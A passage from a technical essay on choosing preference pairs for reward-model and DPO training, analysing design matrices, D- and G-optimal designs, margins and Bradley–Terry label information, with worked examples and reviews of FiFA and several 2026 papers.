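where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two vectors. Dividing by the length $\|\delta\|$ leaves $\|\omega^*\|\cos\alpha$, which depends only on direction. Edit distance and log-probability are imperfect substitutes for that length, but the effect is similar. Making a difference vector ten times longer leaves this ratio unchanged, while multiplying by 100 the pair's contribution to the design matrix, which records how much data the selected pairs provide in each direction. The ratio is also highest for pairs whose difference vectors all point along $\omega^*$, so a subset selected purely by this ratio could have varied prompts and still contain little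 information about any other direction.

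## Why varied, well-separated pairs help in a linear reward model

In a linear reward model, one can calculate exactly how much information a set of pairs provides about the true weights $\omega^*$. A pair with difference vector $\delta$ has a margin of $\delta^\top\omega^*$. For example, suppose an image has two features, detail and match to the prompt, with true weights of 1 and 0.5. If the chosen image is 3 units more detailed than the rejected one and matches the prompt equally well, the difference vector is (3, 0) and the margin is 3.

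Yang and colleagues use a model of this kind to justify FiFA, their method for selecting image pairs with large margins and varied prompts. They argue that such pairs reduce the number of examples needed to learn the reward. The theory they draw on dates from 1960 and is sound. But it supports varying the difference vectors, which varied prompts do not ensure, and only partly supports choosing large margins.

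### The design matrix

Suppose that for each selected pair someone reports a number $r_i$, which is the true margin plus a random error with a variance of 1. Least squares then estimates the weights as

$$\hat\omega = V^{-1}\sum_i r_i\,\delta_i, \qquad V = \sum_i \delta_i\delta_i^\top .$$

$V$ is the design matrix. For a unit vector $u$, $u^\top V u$ equals $\sum_i (u^\top\delta_i)^2$, which is large if many pairs differ strongly in that direction. The smallest eigenvalue of $V$ is the minimum of this sum over all directions. If it is zero, the pairs contain no information about at least one combination of the features. The condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, measures how unevenly the pairs cover the different directions.

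Duan, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient computational algorithms for approximate optimal designs*, write the covariance of the estimated weights as the inverse of the design matrix $V$ times the variance of the errors. The estimated margin of a pair with difference vector $\delta$ therefore has variance proportional to $\delta^\top V^{-1}\delta$, which is called the pair's prediction variance. Every pair in the collection has a prediction variance, whether or not it is in the training subset.

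Consider a collection of four pairs, again with true weights of 1 and 0.5.

| Pair | Difference vector | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 |
| B | (2.8, 0.2) | 2.9 |
| C | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.25 |
| D | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.4 |

Choosing two of the four pairs gives six possible subsets. The next table lists the eigenvalues and determinant of the unweighted sum $V$ for each subset. It also lists the worst-case variance, which is the largest prediction variance over all four pairs when each selected pair has a weight of one half.

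| Pairs kept | Total margin | Smallest eigenvalue | Condition number | Determinant | Worst-case variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5.9 | 0.02 | 790 | 0.36 | 206 |
| A, C | 4.25 | 2.17 | 4.3 | 20.25 | 2 |
| B, C | 4.15 | 2.01 | 4.2 | 16.81 | 2.5 |
| A, D | 3.4 | 0.04 | 230 | 0.36 | 113 |
| B, D | 3.3 | 0.03 | 255 | 0.25 | 135 |
| C, D | 1.65 | 0.05 | 54 | 0.12 | 336 |

Selecting the pairs with the largest margins gives A and B. Both provide evidence that detail matters, but almost none about the match to the prompt. The standard error is 0.33 for the first weight and 6.8 for the second, so the data can't establish whether the second weight, whose true value is 0.5, is positive. Replacing B with C leaves the first standard error at 0.33 and cuts the second to 0.68. This lowers the total margin by 1.65, but within this model the improvement is clearly worth it.

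A larger smallest eigenvalue does not always mean a lower worst-case variance. C and D have a larger smallest eigenvalue than A and B, but also a higher worst-case variance. The direction that C and D cover worst is close to the direction in which A and B are long, so a reward model fitted to C and D predicts the margins of A and B poorly.

It also depends on the units of the features, as does the condition number. If the units for matching the prompt were ten times smaller, every second coordinate would be ten times larger. The condition number would then be 10 for A and B and 25 for A and C, which reverses their order, although the pairs contain the same information. The worst-case variances would still be 206 and 2. Comparing subsets by eigenvalues therefore requires putting the features on a sensible common scale first.

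### G-optimal and D-optimal designs

The worst-case variance is the basis of one of the two main criteria for choosing data in a linear model. A design gives each candidate pair $i$ a weight $\pi_i$, and the weights add up to one. The weighted design matrix is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i\,\delta_i\delta_i^\top,$$

and a G-optimal design minimizes

$$g(\pi) = \max_i\;\delta_i^\top V(\pi)^{-1}\delta_i .$$

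A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of $V(\pi)$. Duan and colleagues explain that this gives the smallest joint confidence region for the weights. In the example, the region for A and B has 7.5 times the area of the region for A and C.

In *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (1960), Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that the two criteria have the same solutions. If the difference vectors span all $d$ features, the following statements are equivalent:

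- $\pi$ minimizes the worst-case variance $g(\pi)$.
- $\pi$ maximizes the determinant of $V(\pi)$.
- $g(\pi) = d$.

The worst-case variance can't be lower than $d$ because the average of the prediction variances, weighted by the design, is the trace of $V(\pi)^{-1}V(\pi)$, which is always $d$, and the largest variance must be at least as large as this average. A D-optimal design reaches this minimum. When a little weight moves to one pair, the logarithm of the determinant changes at a rate equal to that pair's prediction variance minus $d$. At the maximum, no such move can increase the determinant, so no pair has a variance above $d$.

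The theorem makes it easy to check whether a design is optimal. With half the weight on A and half on C, the prediction variances are 2 for A, 1.70 for B, 2 for C and 0.05 for D. The largest variance equals the number of features, so no other weighting of the four pairs can give a lower worst-case variance. Equal weights on all four pairs give a worst-case variance of 3.9, for pair C.

Duan and colleagues find D-optimal weights by repeatedly multiplying each pair's weight by its prediction variance divided by $d$. If all four weights start at 0.25, one step gives about 0.27 for A, 0.23 for B, 0.49 for C and 0.01 for D. Further steps slowly move B's weight to A.

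The theorem is harder to apply to selecting preference pairs, mainly because it allows any fractional weights, whereas a subset of $K$ pairs gives each pair a weight of either $1/K$ or zero. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that with a fixed number of observations, the two criteria can have different solutions, which are often hard to find. Duan and colleagues cite a proof that the exact D-optimal problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Rounding the fractional weights works well if one can observe the same pair many times.

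An optimal design may also repeat the same questions many times. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem to questions with several answers in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, and show that there is an optimal design that uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ questions, however many are available. In the example, a budget of 100 observations would be split into 50 of A and 50 of C. Diversity in this theory means covering every direction, and near-copies are useful because they average out the noise, whereas nearest-neighbour entropy penalizes them.

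### FiFA's theorem

The theorem that Yang and colleagues state converts the worst-case variance into a number of observations. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\rho$, and observe pair $i$

$$n_i = \left\lceil \frac{2\,\pi_i\,g(\pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\rho}\right\rceil$$

times. Then, for any given pair in the collection, the estimated margin exceeds the true one by at most $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\rho$. The theorem assumes that the reward is linear and that the errors are 1-subgaussian, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

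Their proof, in an appendix, starts from a standard result for least squares. With probability at least $1-\rho$, the overestimate for a fixed difference vector $\delta$ is less than

$$\sqrt{2\,\delta^\top V^{-1}\delta\,\log(1/\rho)} .$$

The appendix then defines G-optimal design and states the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, but doesn't show how the formula for $n_i$ follows. With $n_i$ observations of each pair, $V$ is at least $2g(\pi)\log(1/\rho)/\varepsilon^2$ times as large as $V(\pi)$ in every direction, so the prediction variance of every candidate is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\log(1/\rho))$. Substituting this bound into the square root gives $\varepsilon$.

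In the four-pair example, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 5% require 24 observations each of A and C, or 48 in total. Using A and B instead would require 2,468 each, or 4,936 in total. This is the best argument for diversity in the linear model, because A and B have the larger margins but still require about 100 times as much data.

The guarantee covers only one pair at a time, and only errors that are overestimates. Covering errors in both directions for all 850,000 or so pairs in FiFA's image collection would require replacing $\log(1/\rho)$ with $\log(2N/\rho)$, where $N$ is the number of pairs. At a failure probability of 5%, that takes about six times as many observations. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound that covers all questions at once and does not depend on how many there are, but the number of observations it requires grows with $d^2$ instead of $d$.

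The number of features is a serious problem in practice. With 1,000 features and the same tolerance and failure probability, even an optimal design needs about 24,000 observations to cover a single pair, but FiFA keeps 5,000 pairs. If there are more features than pairs, the smallest eigenvalue is zero for every subset, so the theorem doesn't apply. One would first have to reduce the number of features or add a penalty on large weights.

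### Does diversity raise the smallest eigenvalue?

Yang and colleagues connect the theorem with FiFA by arguing that diverse feature vectors guarantee a larger smallest eigenvalue, and that this supports selecting varied prompts. The first claim is roughly right if "diverse" means that the difference vectors point in different directions, but they also need to be long enough. For example, (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are at right angles and have the best possible condition number, 1, but their smallest eigenvalue is only 0.01, about half that of A and B.

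The theory supports varying prompts less strongly than it supports varying difference vectors. Any features that describe only the prompt, such as its subject, have the same value for both outputs and cancel in the difference vector, so varying them adds nothing to the design matrix. This problem is not visible in the appendix, which models the features and rewards of single images, while the theorem in the main text concerns differences between two images. The algebra is the same for both, but prompts about different subjects will tend to spread out the feature vectors of single images even if every pair has the same difference vector.

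Prompt diversity does help if the value of a visual quality depends on the prompt. Sharp detail may improve a photograph and spoil a watercolour. A linear model can represent this by using products of prompt features and image features. If $u(x)$ is the vector of prompt features and $v(y)$ the vector of image features, the difference vector is

$$\delta = u(x)\otimes\big[v(y_w)-v(y_l)\big],$$

where $\otimes$ means that one multiplies every entry of the first vector by every entry of the second. PickScore has this form, apart from a constant factor, because its reward is the inner product of a prompt vector and an image vector. If $u(x)$ has more than one entry and all the pairs have the same prompt, the smallest eigenvalue is zero. Varied prompts are therefore necessary in such a model. They are not sufficient, because the smallest eigenvalue is also zero if the chosen image differs from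 the rejected one in the same way every time.

In a favourable case, deliberate coverage can work much better than random selection. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a set of $L$ questions with two answers each, where people rate every answer separately. Only one answer, in the last question, provides any information about the second feature. Drawing $n$ questions at random gives a smallest eigenvalue of $n/L$ on average, which is 5 for 1,000 questions and 5,000 draws. An optimal design would use half the draws on the last question and reach 2,500.

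That advantage comes from asking the same question 2,500 times. A finished dataset may contain only one such pair, labeled once, and a selection rule cannot add more labels. A rule that keeps the pair would still do better than a random subset that misses it, but the smallest eigenvalue would be at most 1.

### Do large margins lengthen the difference vectors?

The other part of FiFA's argument is that pairs with large margins are likely to have long difference vectors, which increase the eigenvalues of the design matrix. The margin does guarantee a minimum length. Since $\delta^\top\omega^*$ can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths,

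$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{m}{\|\omega^*\|} .$$

In the example, $\omega^*$ has a length of 1.12, so a margin of 3 requires a difference vector at least 2.68 long.

The converse does not hold, because a pair with a small margin can have a long difference vector. Suppose one image scores 2 units higher than the other on detail but 4 units lower on matching the prompt. The difference vector is (2, −4), with a margin of 0 and a length of 4.5. Together with A, this pair would give a smallest eigenvalue of 6.4, nearly three times that of A and C. A filter based on margin would drop this pair first, even though it is informative about how much detail makes up for a poor match to the prompt.

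The design matrix also shows exactly what large margins add:

$$\omega^{*\top}V\,\omega^* = \sum_i m_i^2 .$$

Large margins increase the total in the direction of the true weights, but not necessarily in the directions at right angles to it, and they can easily make the conditioning worse. If A is already in the subset, adding D (margin 0.4) gives almost twice the smallest eigenvalue that adding B (margin 2.9) does, and a much lower worst-case variance (113 against 206). B and D both have a second coordinate of 0.2, but the large difference in detail in B makes the effect of that 0.2 harder to isolate.

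Yang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue in the appendix that prediction errors matter most in the direction of the true weights, where good outputs lie, and that large margins reduce the errors there. That conclusion does not follow, because the error in a direction depends on the inverse of the whole design matrix. A and B have a larger sum of squared margins than A and C (17.4 against 10.6). But for a pair whose difference vector equals $\omega^*$, the prediction variance under plain sums is 10.25 with A and B and only 0.19 with A and C. The variance is higher with A and B because they provide little information about the match to the prompt, which is part of the true weights.

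Errors along the true weights probably matter less than errors at right angles to them, which can change the ranking. If the estimate were 1.2 times the true weights, every reward would be 20% too large in magnitude, but the model would still rank all outputs correctly. An estimate of (1, −0.5) would reverse the correct order of the two outputs in pair C.

Long difference vectors help by making the signal larger relative to the noise. With only one feature, the G-optimal design puts all the weight on the longest difference vector, which also has the largest margin, so selecting by margin is correct. With several features, length helps provided the directions stay varied. If D were ten times as long, at (3, 2), it would be useful alongside A, and the smallest eigenvalue would be 1.8. DCRM removes this advantage of length by dividing the margin by the distance between the outputs.

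However, length does not lower the G-criterion in the way that FiFA's explanation suggests. If every candidate's difference vector is ten times longer, $V(\pi)$ is 100 times larger and its inverse 100 times smaller, so every value of $\delta^\top V(\pi)^{-1}\delta$ stays the same. The best possible worst-case variance is still $d$, so the theorem requires the same number of observations for a given $\varepsilon$, although an error of 0.5 is less serious when typical margins are 30 instead of 3. Selecting long vectors lowers $g(\pi)$ only if they are long compared with the rest of the collection and cover the directions needed to estimate the other candidates' margins.

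### Why separate scores cannot ensure coverage

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, a method for selecting safety data for language models, use a determinant to keep the smallest eigenvalue from getting too low. The idea is simple for a design matrix. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and none of them exceeds the largest, $\lambda_{\max}$. With $d$ features, the smallest eigenvalue therefore satisfies

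$$\lambda_{\min} \ge \frac{\det V}{\lambda_{\max}^{\,d-1}} .$$

With two features, the two sides are equal. For A and C, for example, 20.25 divided by the largest eigenvalue of 9.33 gives 2.17.

The bound loosens quickly as the number of features grows. If one of ten eigenvalues is 2 and the others are 1, it guarantees a smallest eigenvalue of only about 0.004, although the true value is 1. It also depends on the largest eigenvalue staying about the same, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A and B have about three times the determinant of C and D but less than half the smallest eigenvalue, because most of their determinant comes from one very large eigenvalue. Maximizing the determinant is a reasonable way to avoid neglected directions, but it does not maximize the smallest eigenvalue.

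Zhang and colleagues apply the bound to a different matrix, with one row and one column per selected pair. Each entry is the product of two pairs' strengths and a measure of their similarity. Two identical pairs make the determinant zero, so this matrix penalizes repetition as well as poor coverage. A design matrix doesn't penalize repetition, and keeping two copies each of A and C doubles both of its eigenvalues but makes the pair-by-pair matrix singular. The bound on the pair-by-pair matrix therefore shows that the selected pairs aren't redundant, which is related to covering the features well but isn't the same.

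Either matrix shows why it isn't enough to score each pair separately and keep the highest scores. If the score is the squared length of the difference vector, two copies of (3, 0) have a total of 18, and so do (3, 0) and (0, 3). The first set has eigenvalues of 18 and 0, and the second has 9 and 9. The total score equals the sum of the eigenvalues, regardless of how evenly that sum is divided among them.

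Other scores have the same problem, because the value of a pair depends on what is already in the set. When one adds a pair with difference vector $\delta$ to a set with an invertible design matrix $V$, the new determinant is

$$\det(V+\delta\delta^\top) = \det V\,\big(1+\delta^\top V^{-1}\delta\big) .$$

A method that adds one pair at a time to maximize the determinant should therefore choose the pair with the largest prediction variance and recompute the variances after each choice. If A and C are already in the set, adding B raises the determinant from 20.25 to 37.4, while adding D raises it to 20.7. Adding a second copy of A or C instead would raise it to 40.5, so repeating a pair can increase the determinant more than adding a new one.

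Computing the prediction variances only once, using the whole collection, can leave the selected subset with no data in some directions. Suppose a collection has ten copies of A and two copies of C. Under plain sums, each copy of A has a prediction variance of 0.1 and each copy of C has 0.5, because the rarer vector is harder to predict. A subset of the two highest-scoring vectors would therefore contain both copies of C and no data in A's direction.

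FiFA also ranks pairs by scores computed once, without computing difference vectors or a design matrix. The theorem therefore supports the general idea but does not show that FiFA's algorithm finds a good design.

### Limits of the linear model

The theorem is about learning the reward, but FiFA already has a reward model when it starts selecting pairs and uses it to compute their margins. If that model were accurate and linear, its weights would be known and there would be nothing left to estimate. Well-chosen pairs could plausibly still help the image model learn the reward faster, but showing this requires a separate argument about how DPO changes an image model.

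An accurate reward also does not ensure good outputs. The guarantee covers the margins of pairs in the collection, but a tuned model may produce images with unusual features, for which the prediction variance can be much higher. The model may also be unable to produce the images that the reward favours. Real rewards are unlikely to be exactly linear in any fixed set of features, so adding more pairs reduces the random error but not the error from assuming linearity.

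The linear model explains why two well-chosen pairs can be almost as good as the whole collection and better than two random ones, but not how a subset could beat full-data training. Adding a pair to the design matrix can never increase any prediction variance. With plain sums, the largest prediction variance is 1.00 for A and C and 0.97 for all four pairs. Any advantage over the full data must therefore come from something outside the model, such as unusually noisy labels or a limited number of training steps.

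The theorem's least realistic assumption about preference data is that observations are real-valued. An observation of pair A might be 2.6 or 3.3, the error has the same typical size for every pair, and a long difference vector makes the signal easier to distinguish from the error. Annotators only say which output they prefer, and under Bradley–Terry, about 95% of them choose the same output when the margin is 3.

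## How yes-or-no labels change the value of a large margin

A label shows which output won but not by how much, and it loses the most information when the margin is large. Twenty annotators would all pick the same output about 38% of the time at a margin of 3 and about 95% of the time at a margin of 6, so even a unanimous result is weak evidence for one margin over the other. A single real-valued observation with a standard error of 1, as the linear model assumes, would identify the correct margin of the two 93% of the time.

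### The information in one label

Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down unknown weights. For a single comparison it takes only a few lines to derive. Let $y$ be 1 if the annotator picks the first output and 0 otherwise, let $\delta$ be the first output's features minus the second's, and let $p = \sigma(\delta^\top\omega^*)$. The log-likelihood of the label is $y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$. Since the derivative of $\sigma$ is $p(1-p)$, most terms cancel and the gradient with respect to the weights is $(y-p)\,\delta$. The variance of $y$ is $p(1-p)$, so the covariance matrix of the gradient, which is the Fisher information, is $p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$. For a set of pairs, it adds up to

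$$V_{\text{label}} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta_i\delta_i^\top .$$

This is the design matrix with a weight on each outer product. With many labels, its inverse is roughly the covariance of the fitted parameters. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.25 for a tie to 0.17 at a margin of 1.25, 0.045 at 3 and 0.0025 at 6. At a margin of 3, it therefore takes about 22 yes-or-no labels to provide as much information as one real-valued observation.

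### The most informative margin

Suppose the two outputs of a pair move further apart in a fixed direction. The difference vector and the margin $m$ grow in proportion, so the outer product grows with $m^2$ while the weight shrinks. The information about the reward in that direction is proportional to

$$m^2\,p(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $m(2p-1) = 2$. The solution is a margin of about 2.4, at which 92% of annotators choose the better output. The table also shows how many labels it takes to estimate the margin with a standard error of 10%.

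| Margin | Share choosing the better output | $m^2p(1-p)$ | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.04 | 2,600 |
| 1.25 | 78% | 0.27 | 370 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 | 250 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 350 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 1,130 |

The peak is broad. Any margin between 1.5 and 3.5 gives at least three quarters of the maximum information, so there is no need to aim for exactly 2.4. But a margin of 6 is less than a quarter as informative as a margin of 3, so a rule that always prefers the wider margin would choose the less informative pair.

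*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses the same expression in a proof. When each pair tests a different feature, the number of labels needed to establish which output is better is proportional to $1/(m^2p(1-p))$. This calculation requires the confidence interval around the estimated margin to exclude zero, which is stricter than necessary for wide margins. If two outputs were tied, the probability of seven labels in a row favoring a particular one would be below 1%. At a margin of 6, seven such labels in a row are almost certain, while at 2.4 they occur only about half the time. A wider margin always makes it easier to tell which output is better, and the peak at 2.4 applies only to estimating how much better it is.

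When a reward model uses several features, the relative sizes of their weights matter as well as their signs. Predicting whether people prefer an image with more detail but a poorer match to its prompt requires the ratio of the weights on detail and prompt match, which can't be worked out from the fact that both are positive.

The peak also depends on keeping the direction of the difference vector fixed. If the vector grows in a direction at right angles to the true weights, the margin and the factor $p(1-p)$ stay the same, so the information keeps growing. For example, the trade-off pair from the linear model has a difference vector of (2, −4) and a margin of zero, so $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum of 0.25.

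### Reweighting the four pairs

Pairs A, B, C and D from the linear example have margins of 3, 2.9, 1.25 and 0.4, so their weights are 0.045, 0.049, 0.173 and 0.240. The next table compares the determinants with and without these weights. The standard errors assume 100 labels for each pair in the subset, and the true reward weights are 1 for detail and 0.5 for the match to the prompt.

| Pairs kept | Determinant, real-valued | Determinant, labels | Standard error, detail | Standard error, match |
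|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 20.25 | 0.158 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| B, C | 16.81 | 0.144 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| C, D | 0.12 | 0.0051 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| A, D | 0.36 | 0.0039 | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| B, D | 0.25 | 0.0030 | 0.20 | 1.17 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.0008 | 0.16 | 3.14 |

A and C are still the best choice with yes-or-no labels, so the argument for varied difference vectors still holds. C and D, which had the lowest determinant with real-valued observations, now come third, while A and B, the pairs with the largest margins, drop to last place. The order of their worst-case variances also reverses, from 206 for A and B and 336 for C and D with real-valued observations to about 4,340 and 1,410 with yes-or-no labels. Choosing A and the trade-off pair would be better than any of these, with a determinant of 1.63, ten times that of A and C.

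The ranking also depends on the size of the true weights. If they were 3 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 0.5, every margin would triple, and C and D would become the best subset, with nearly eight times the determinant of the next-best subset. This makes the result hard to use, since the labels are collected to estimate the true weights. A proxy margin can replace the true one only after it has been calibrated.

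### Why D-optimal rules can stall

Zhao and Jun make a different criticism of D-optimal and G-optimal rules: both depend only on the width of the confidence intervals for the margins, not on where the intervals lie. Suppose the interval for one pair runs from 2 to 6. It is wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so there is no doubt about which output is better. An interval from −0.2 to 0.4 for a second pair is much narrower, but it contains zero, so either output could be better. A G-optimal rule would still choose the first pair to label next.

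Their alternative divides each pair's prediction variance by its squared margin. If $\pi$ gives each candidate pair its share of the labels, the best shares minimize

$$\max_i \frac{\delta_i^\top H(\pi)^{-1}\delta_i}{(\delta_i^\top\omega^*)^2}, \qquad H(\pi) = \sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(1-p_j)\,\delta_j\delta_j^\top .$$

Their simpler algorithm uses estimated margins because the true ones are unknown. At each step it picks the pair for which the half-width of the interval minus the absolute estimated margin is largest, then refits the model. They prove that this can save many labels. Suppose each of $d$ features has its own pair, and all the margins are 1 except one, which has a small value $\epsilon$. To order every pair correctly, a G-optimal rule needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while their algorithm needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 features and a smallest margin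 of 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

They tested the algorithm on Anthropic's HH dialogues with a linear reward model on top of a frozen language model, adding 50 labels at a time and averaging over 50 runs. D-optimal selection did well early on and then improved little. Picking the pairs with the smallest estimated margins started slowly and caught up. Their rule, which combines the two signals, had the highest accuracy throughout. They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Their rule again did better than the others on average, but its lead over D-optimal selection was small, and some confidence intervals included zero.

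A further test on synthetic data shows the risk of selecting pairs for their small margins. Of 100 pairs, 40 had small margins, and their difference vectors all lay along the same line, apart from the small component that produced the margin. Selecting near-ties put most of the labels on these pairs and too few on the remaining directions, so it did worse than every other method, including random selection.

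Ordering every pair correctly may be the wrong goal, though, when tuning a generative model. In the example with the small margin, half the labels go to a pair whose outputs differ by only 0.1 in reward, and a model that gets this pair wrong loses almost no reward. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the model tuned with it.

### Choosing pairs for the tuned model

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) start from the quality of the tuned model instead. Labelling outputs costs much more than generating them, so they propose generating many outputs per prompt and sending only the most useful pairs to annotators. A design $D$ is a probability distribution over the possible pairs. The developer draws $n$ pairs from it, has them labelled and runs DPO on them.

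For each pair, let $g$ be the gradient of its implicit margin with respect to the model's parameters. In a linear model, $g$ is $\beta$ times the difference vector. The design covariance is the average outer product,

$$\Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[g\,g^\top\big].$$

The coverage condition requires the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_D$ to be above zero, counting only directions that some available comparison could reveal. If the outputs share no features, this means the comparisons must link all the outputs for a prompt, directly or through other outputs.

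Their main theorem bounds how far the tuned model falls short of the best possible one, measured by true reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Once $n$ is large enough, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big)$$

with high probability, where $C$ is a constant. A lower bound of the same form holds for any way of fitting the model, so the trace describes the problem itself and not just a weakness of DPO. The matrix $I$ shows how much the best model's outputs for a given prompt vary in each direction. In the four-pair example with real-valued observations, suppose the outputs vary equally in detail and match. The trace for A and B is then about 80 times that for A and C. If the outputs vary only in detail, the two subsets have the same trace. Diversity is therefore valuable only in directions where the tuned model has a choice to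 make.

The design covariance omits the factor $p(1-p)$, although the labels follow Bradley–Terry. The proof assumes bounded rewards, which keeps the factor above some minimum, so it can be absorbed into the constants. This is legitimate, but it can hide large variation in the factor, which changes a hundredfold if margins range from 0 to 6.

There is also a practical reason to leave this factor out. The ideal design depends on the best model's parameters, which nobody knows, so Han and colleagues use the reference model's parameters instead. At the reference model, every implicit margin is zero, so the factor is 0.25 for every pair. A designer who has no labels yet and no separate reward model therefore has no grounds for discounting wide margins.

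In synthetic tests with known rewards, the design based on the reference model did almost as well as the ideal one, and both needed fewer labels than random pairs. Pairing the reference model's most likely outputs worked badly. In the simpler test, the true rewards were close together, so the factor would have made little difference there.

Two tests used language models. On film reviews, with positive sentiment as the reward, Han and colleagues tuned GPT-2-large on only 175 comparisons. They used the design either to choose prompts from a pool of 1,000 or to choose one pair from eight outputs per prompt. Either way, the model achieved higher reward for the same amount of drift than it did with arbitrary pairs. On the HH dialogues, they used the design to select 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs and tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on them. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this model won more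 comparisons against the chosen outputs in the test set than one tuned on an arbitrary subset of the same size. The HH pairs already had labels, so this result is also evidence that such a design can help select from an existing labelled dataset. But none of the baselines selects by margin, so the tests do not show which of the two criteria is better.

### Large margins can break the links between outputs

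The coverage condition resembles what Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call connectivity. Connectivity measures how strongly two reward functions that disagree about some test pairs also disagree about the training pairs, in the worst case over all such functions. In a linear model it is a smallest eigenvalue. Their accuracy bound improves with both margin and connectivity, because a larger margin leaves more room for estimation error before two outputs swap places in the ranking, and higher connectivity reduces that error.

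They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four collections and tested all of them on UltraFeedback.

| Training collection | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat the two collections with low connectivity. Performance didn't follow connectivity exactly, since PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and the comparison covers only four collections. Some of the more direct evidence that the two criteria work together comes from a synthetic experiment, where changing the rejected outputs to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were large.

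The two criteria also conflict. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), by the same three researchers, studies pairs whose chosen output is the best of $N$ samples for a prompt. ($N$ is the number of samples here, not the number of pairs in a collection.) If the rejected output is an independent random sample, fitting Bradley–Terry gives a margin of about $(N-1)\log(0.9/0.5)$ between an output that is better than 90% of what the generating model produces and one that is better than 50%. This margin grows steadily with $N$, from 0.6 for $N=2$ to 4.1 for $N=8$. But comparisons between weaker outputs become rarer. The chosen output comes from the lower half of the distribution 25% of the time with two samples and 0.4% of the time with eight. Pairing the best output with the worst reduces the variety of comparisons further, and for large $N$ nearly every comparison is between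 the same two extremes.

Their bound on the estimation error shrinks as the number of training pairs or $N^2$ times the connectivity increases, but connectivity can fall exponentially as $N$ grows. A large $N$ should therefore help when pairs are scarce, and a small $N$ should do as well or better when they are plentiful. The bound assumes that rewards stay within fixed limits even though the fitted rewards grow with $N$, so it doesn't fully reflect how little information labels provide at very wide margins.

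On synthetic data, the best $N$ fell as the training set grew. From 8,192 pairs onwards, $N=2$ matched or beat larger values, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 points higher than that of $N=8$. On UltraFeedback prompts, with a strong reward model as the ground truth, small $N$ came to match larger values as the training set grew but never beat them. Training on 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, though the $N=2$ set needed half as many generated outputs. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less on UltraFeedback because the test pairs do not cover all outputs evenly.

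They advise using a large $N$ when human labels are scarce, but this saves human effort only if people can pick out the best of many outputs at a glance, which is more plausible for images than for long answers. They say that finding the best output takes at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The whole tournament takes $N-1$ comparisons, or 15 for $N=16$. At that rate, the 2,048 pairs would take about 30,700 human comparisons, against 8,192 for the other set.

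### When annotators do not follow Bradley–Terry

The peak at 2.4 assumes that annotators err exactly as often as Bradley–Terry predicts. A common argument for wider margins is that real annotators make other mistakes, but whether it holds depends on the kind of mistake.

If annotators react as though every margin were half its true size, the most informative margin doubles to 4.8. A constant bias among annotators is another reason to use wide margins. For example, if they treat extra length as worth 0.5 in reward and the better answer is the shorter one, only 48% choose it at a true margin of 0.4, and collecting more labels only strengthens the evidence for the wrong answer. The share choosing the better answer rises to 92% at a true margin of 3.

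Careless slips have the opposite effect. Suppose 10% of the labels are coin flips. At a true margin of 3, the better output then wins 91% of the time, which looks like a margin of 2.3. At a true margin of 6, it wins 95% of the time, which looks like 2.9. A true margin of 0.4 shrinks only to 0.36. The most informative margin falls to about 2, even if the developer knows how common the slips are. In the check by Lin and colleagues, GPT-4 disagreed with 17% of the human labels even in the group with the widest proxy margins. Slips may therefore not be rare, though errors by GPT-4 or the proxy could also explain the disagreement.

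A margin filter changes how often each kind of pair appears. When labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, this can change which reward function fitting recovers, as well as how precisely one can estimate it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting such labels recovers the Bradley–Terry model closest to the actual choice frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. They confirmed this by distorting the choice frequencies in a synthetic data set without changing the closest model. The fitted rewards still converged on that model, but with 131,072 pairs the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 without the distortion.

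### When the labels already exist

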